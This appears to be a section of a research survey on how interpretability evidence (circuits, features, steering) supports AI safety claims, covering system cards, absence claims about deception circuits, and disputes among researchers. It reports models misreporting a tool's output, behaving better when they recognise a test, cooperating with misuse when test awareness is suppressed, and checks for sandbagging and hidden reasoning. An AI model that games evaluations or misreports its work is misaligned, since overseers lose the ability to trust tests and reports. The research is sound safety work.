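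Claims about how a model will behave on new inputs need to be tested with predictions that could turn out wrong. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) suggests looking for a minimal change to a prompt that has a predictable effect, such as stopping a model from acting deceptively. For the assistant, the analyst might predict that it will still produce the link if the instruction is inside a table but not if it is in an image caption, and then count how many such predictions are correct. For comparison, someone who has read only the transcripts should predict the outcomes of the same cases. Existing results are discouraging, since IOI circuits miss most of the model's errors and tools that read activations did not improve predictions in CHIVE.

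### Use in system cards and audits

The clearest use of a circuit in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 supports a claim about a single output. The model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user.

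An attribution graph suggested a more benign cause. One mechanism attended to the tool's result and promoted an answer ending in 92. A stronger one attended to an answer ending in 91, which the model had already computed while reading the question. However, features for deception and mistakes became active after the model had written 491. Anthropic concluded that the earlier computation caused the wrong report, and that the model then recognised it as misleading. Anthropic describes no intervention on the graph's features that would confirm the cause.

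Other findings in the card relied on activations without a circuit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, a model trained to describe activations in words showed that Opus 4.6 had inferred the user's supposed native language long before it switched. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a method of this kind helped researchers find the training data responsible. This is more useful to a developer than a description of the switch because it identifies something to fix.

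Internal evidence has had its largest effect on safety tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism behind it.

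Anthropic repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6, with random directions as a control. Suppressing the difference between "testing" and "conversation" made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts. This could mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests, or that considering whether a request is a test is part of how it recognises misuse. In three scenarios about sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime and blackmail, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero under every intervention. But in the blackmail scenario, the activations often still indicated awareness of a test after the model had mostly stopped mentioning it, so the low rate is only limited evidence of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

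Opus 4.6's awareness of tests also limited an outside audit. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, found no egregious misalignment. But the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic states that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Features can also point researchers to transcripts they would not otherwise read. Some features for test awareness gave true positives in about one in 1,000 of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning transcripts. From these transcripts, researchers identified several kinds of training environment that made the model suspicious, including tasks with missing data or a false theorem to prove. Researchers also inspected the features whose activity changed most during later training and saw no particularly concerning pattern. The same inspection of Sonnet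 4.5 had found a dramatic rise in test awareness.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the interpretability findings in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists similar uses. Features for backdoors and malware were active while the model exploited a trick it called "sneaky". In about 6.5% of turns in audit conversations, descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it considered the scenario a safety test without mentioning this in its output. The feature analyses used early versions of the model, so they are weaker evidence about the released version.

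The central judgements about Opus 4.6's release rested on evidence other than circuits. Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model's abilities and a survey of 16 employees to rule out that it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. None of the misaligned behaviours in the system card affected the decision to deploy the model, though circuits and features helped explain some of them. No claim that the model was safe depended on finding, or failing to find, a particular circuit.

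### Claiming that a mechanism is absent

Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how an absence claim can easily mislead. A team analyses 30% of a model's computation and reports that it "found no deception circuit". A reader may conclude that the model has none, although such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

A simple calculation shows how little the search establishes. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model contains a deception circuit. Let $c$ be the share of the computation that the team examines, and $d$ the probability that it recognises the circuit if the circuit lies in that share. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that it exists after an unsuccessful search is

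$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p\,(1 - cd)}{1 - p\,cd}.$$

With an invented starting probability of 10%, the results are:

| Share examined | Always recognised | Recognised half the time | Never recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.6% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.3% | 10% |

A perfect search of 30% of the model reduces the probability only from 10% to 7.2%. Searching the whole model reduces it to 5.3% if the team would miss half of such circuits. The last column applies to a circuit that responds only to a secret trigger and stays inactive on all the prompts in the search.

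Barez and colleagues assume, only for the sake of the example, that an analyst can measure the share of the model examined. In practice, this is hard to do. In GPT-2 small, 30% of the edges is about 9,700, but an analyst could equally count components, parameters or the share of influence on the output. A deception circuit is also more likely to be in some parts of the model than in others. If the analyst examines the edges with the largest effects on ordinary prompts, a dormant circuit is more likely to be among the unexamined edges.

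Barez and colleagues recommend limiting the claim to what the analyst examined, for example by reporting that no deception circuit was found among the nodes and edges with attribution scores in the top 10%, rather than that none exists. They also want reports to state the tools used and their limitations. For the assistant, a report could make clear what remains unexamined by adding the prompts and the detection rate: "On 2,000 web pages, we found no path from page text to an added link among the top 10% of edges by attribution score. The same search found 17 of 20 such paths that we had planted in test models."

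Analysts can estimate the detection rate $d$ in practice by planting mechanisms in this way. If they plant 20 mechanisms and a search finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of mechanisms drawn from the same source. But a mechanism that arises in ordinary training, or that an attacker hides deliberately, may be harder to find. In a related test, Sam Marks and colleagues asked teams to discover the goal of their hidden-goal model. Barez and colleagues value the exercise because the teams used different techniques that could be compared.

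A search through learned features has further gaps. In another hypothetical example, a team inspects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour after safety training, finds none that cause deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team would not have inspected a feature with a harmless label, which could still contribute to deception. If the features come from a transcoder or another replacement, the claim covers only the replacement. For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider the absence of a deception circuit in a replacement model "far from a useful guarantee".

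Anthropic's claims about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities, are narrower. Researchers suppressed directions for test awareness and refusal while Opus 4.6 worked on two sets of biology tasks. Its accuracy did not change significantly, which Anthropic describes as "no evidence of sandbagging" on those tasks. A separate review of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities also found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges that such an assessment could easily miss sufficiently subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it.

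Some claims of absence don't require a search through the model. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording or punctuation of its written reasoning. Researchers trained two copies of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase that would have removed most hidden content. The copies performed about equally well on a mathematics competition, so any information the paraphrase removed had contributed little to their performance, wherever in the model it might have originated. The result covers one kind of task and an earlier version of the model, but within those limits it is stronger evidence of absence than an unsuccessful search for a circuit.

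A mathematical proof would directly support an absence claim, but only for the inputs it covers, and such proofs do not yet scale to current language models. Anani and colleagues certify that a circuit search is stable, but they say their guarantees are relative to a specific threat model and dataset, and they advise using them alongside other tools.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability will ever support the stronger claims. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao gives two reasons. Behaviour alone may not show whether a model is scheming, and an approach is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give a warning before it fails, if people understand why it works. Gao compares ordinary experiments to adding print statements to a faulty program,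 and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger.

Gao measures progress by whether circuits pass stricter and stricter tests of necessity and sufficiency. The strictest tests that researchers can devise currently give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Gao cites OpenAI's sparse models as evidence of progress, because about six neurons and attention channels in them can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as IOI. By comparison, the IOI circuit has 26 heads, each with 64 such channels. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

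A commenter on Gao's post considers the goal unattainable. They argue that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires accounting for all of the model's detail, to rule out hidden structure that would invalidate the answer. The commenter once had more hope for robust answers that fall short of proof, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that suppress the correct answer make these difficult in practice too.

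Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems with future ones. Examples are discovering a hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complex ones only when those fail. The team lists superposition, self-repair, persistent errors in learned features and long sequences of actions as obstacles to complete understanding, but still regards pursuing it as one reasonable bet among several.

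The team's experience with sparse autoencoders influenced this change. The team had expected classifiers built on interpretable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. It still finds the features useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding a clear route to impact steers people away from fundamental science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

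Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually, and the evidence partly supports this. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change behaviour, often work less well on related but different tasks. Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar danger with proxy tasks. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. But circuits don't reliably generalise to new conditions either, and a tested intervention at least has a measured effect on the behaviour that matters.

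Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is more sceptical of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which scientists don't study by tracing every part. A model's weights can fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind may have to fit in a paragraph. Compressing the weights that far loses unusual cases, where risks often arise. They cite a study of Chinchilla in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task, but those components performed worse when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and to test and adjust behaviour at that level.

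The argument about compression is strongest against absence claims, which have to cover every unusual case. It is much weaker against a claim about one output, because the cause of one wrong answer may be simple even if the model is not. Studying larger patterns does not solve the problem with absence claims, since failing to find a pattern for deception leaves the same doubt as failing to find a circuit. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies more broadly that biologists have not given up on understanding living organisms, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and they are closed and deterministic.

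In *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities*, an article on the research site Groundless, Matt Farr and colleagues question whether decomposing a system into causal parts will remain useful as AI changes. They connect this doubt with older warnings that an advanced system could reach the same harmful result by another internal route. A safety claim based on one route would then no longer apply. Changes in architecture already cause smaller problems of this kind. Many current models divide each MLP into "experts" and use only some of them at a time. Barez and colleagues note that patching a component in one layer can change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the component's own effect from the effect of switching experts.

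*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the dispute between the ambitious and pragmatic approaches to having no agreed end goal. Part of the disagreement disappears once the safety claim is specified. Partial understanding was enough to correct Sonnet 4.5's test results, and a developer can check such a correction by experiment. Ruling out every hidden mechanism would require something close to the complete understanding that Gao wants, and nobody has shown that such understanding is possible for a large model.

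### Circuits beside other evidence

Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability should be one part of "defence in depth", which uses several safeguards in case one fails. They suggest behavioural tests, probes and automated investigations for auditing a model before release. They recommend circuit discovery for monitoring a model during use and for checking whether its stated reasoning matches its computation. They would generally let developers deploy a model that meets well-defined practical thresholds before it is fully understood, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses.

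Combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail on different cases. If a behavioural test and a circuit-based monitor each miss 10% of harmful outputs, together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same outputs. An analyst who built the monitor from failures the behavioural test found has reason to expect a large overlap in what the two miss.

Circuits and deployment controls can also support different parts of a safety case. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from May 2026, distinguishes them by their assumptions. A control such as human approval for every payment limits the risk whatever the model's goals are, as long as people follow the procedure, while mechanistic evidence limits it only if the model has the claimed property.

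The paper considers behavioural tests sufficient for claims that evaluators can break down into testable parts, but not for claims that a model has no hidden objectives. It also discusses the objection that mechanistic evidence might be as fragile as behavioural evidence, since ablating a circuit can have predictable effects even if the circuit does not perform the computation that matters for safety. In response, it proposes testing the methods in a pilot. If the results are not reproducible, it recommends that regulators narrow the claims they ask developers to support instead of accepting weaker evidence.

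The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains two provisions for which circuits might provide evidence. Annex IV lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare, including the system's general logic and main design choices, its testing procedures and results, foreseeable risks, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

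Neither provision requires a circuit or any other account of a model's internal mechanism. If a provider did describe a circuit as part of a system's general logic, the claim would cover a whole distribution of inputs, and the documentation would need evidence that covers it too. An explanation under Article 86 concerns one decision, so a well-controlled patching experiment could contribute to it. For a rejected loan application, the bank could also change the stated income, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. The applicant may learn more from that than from a list of attention heads.
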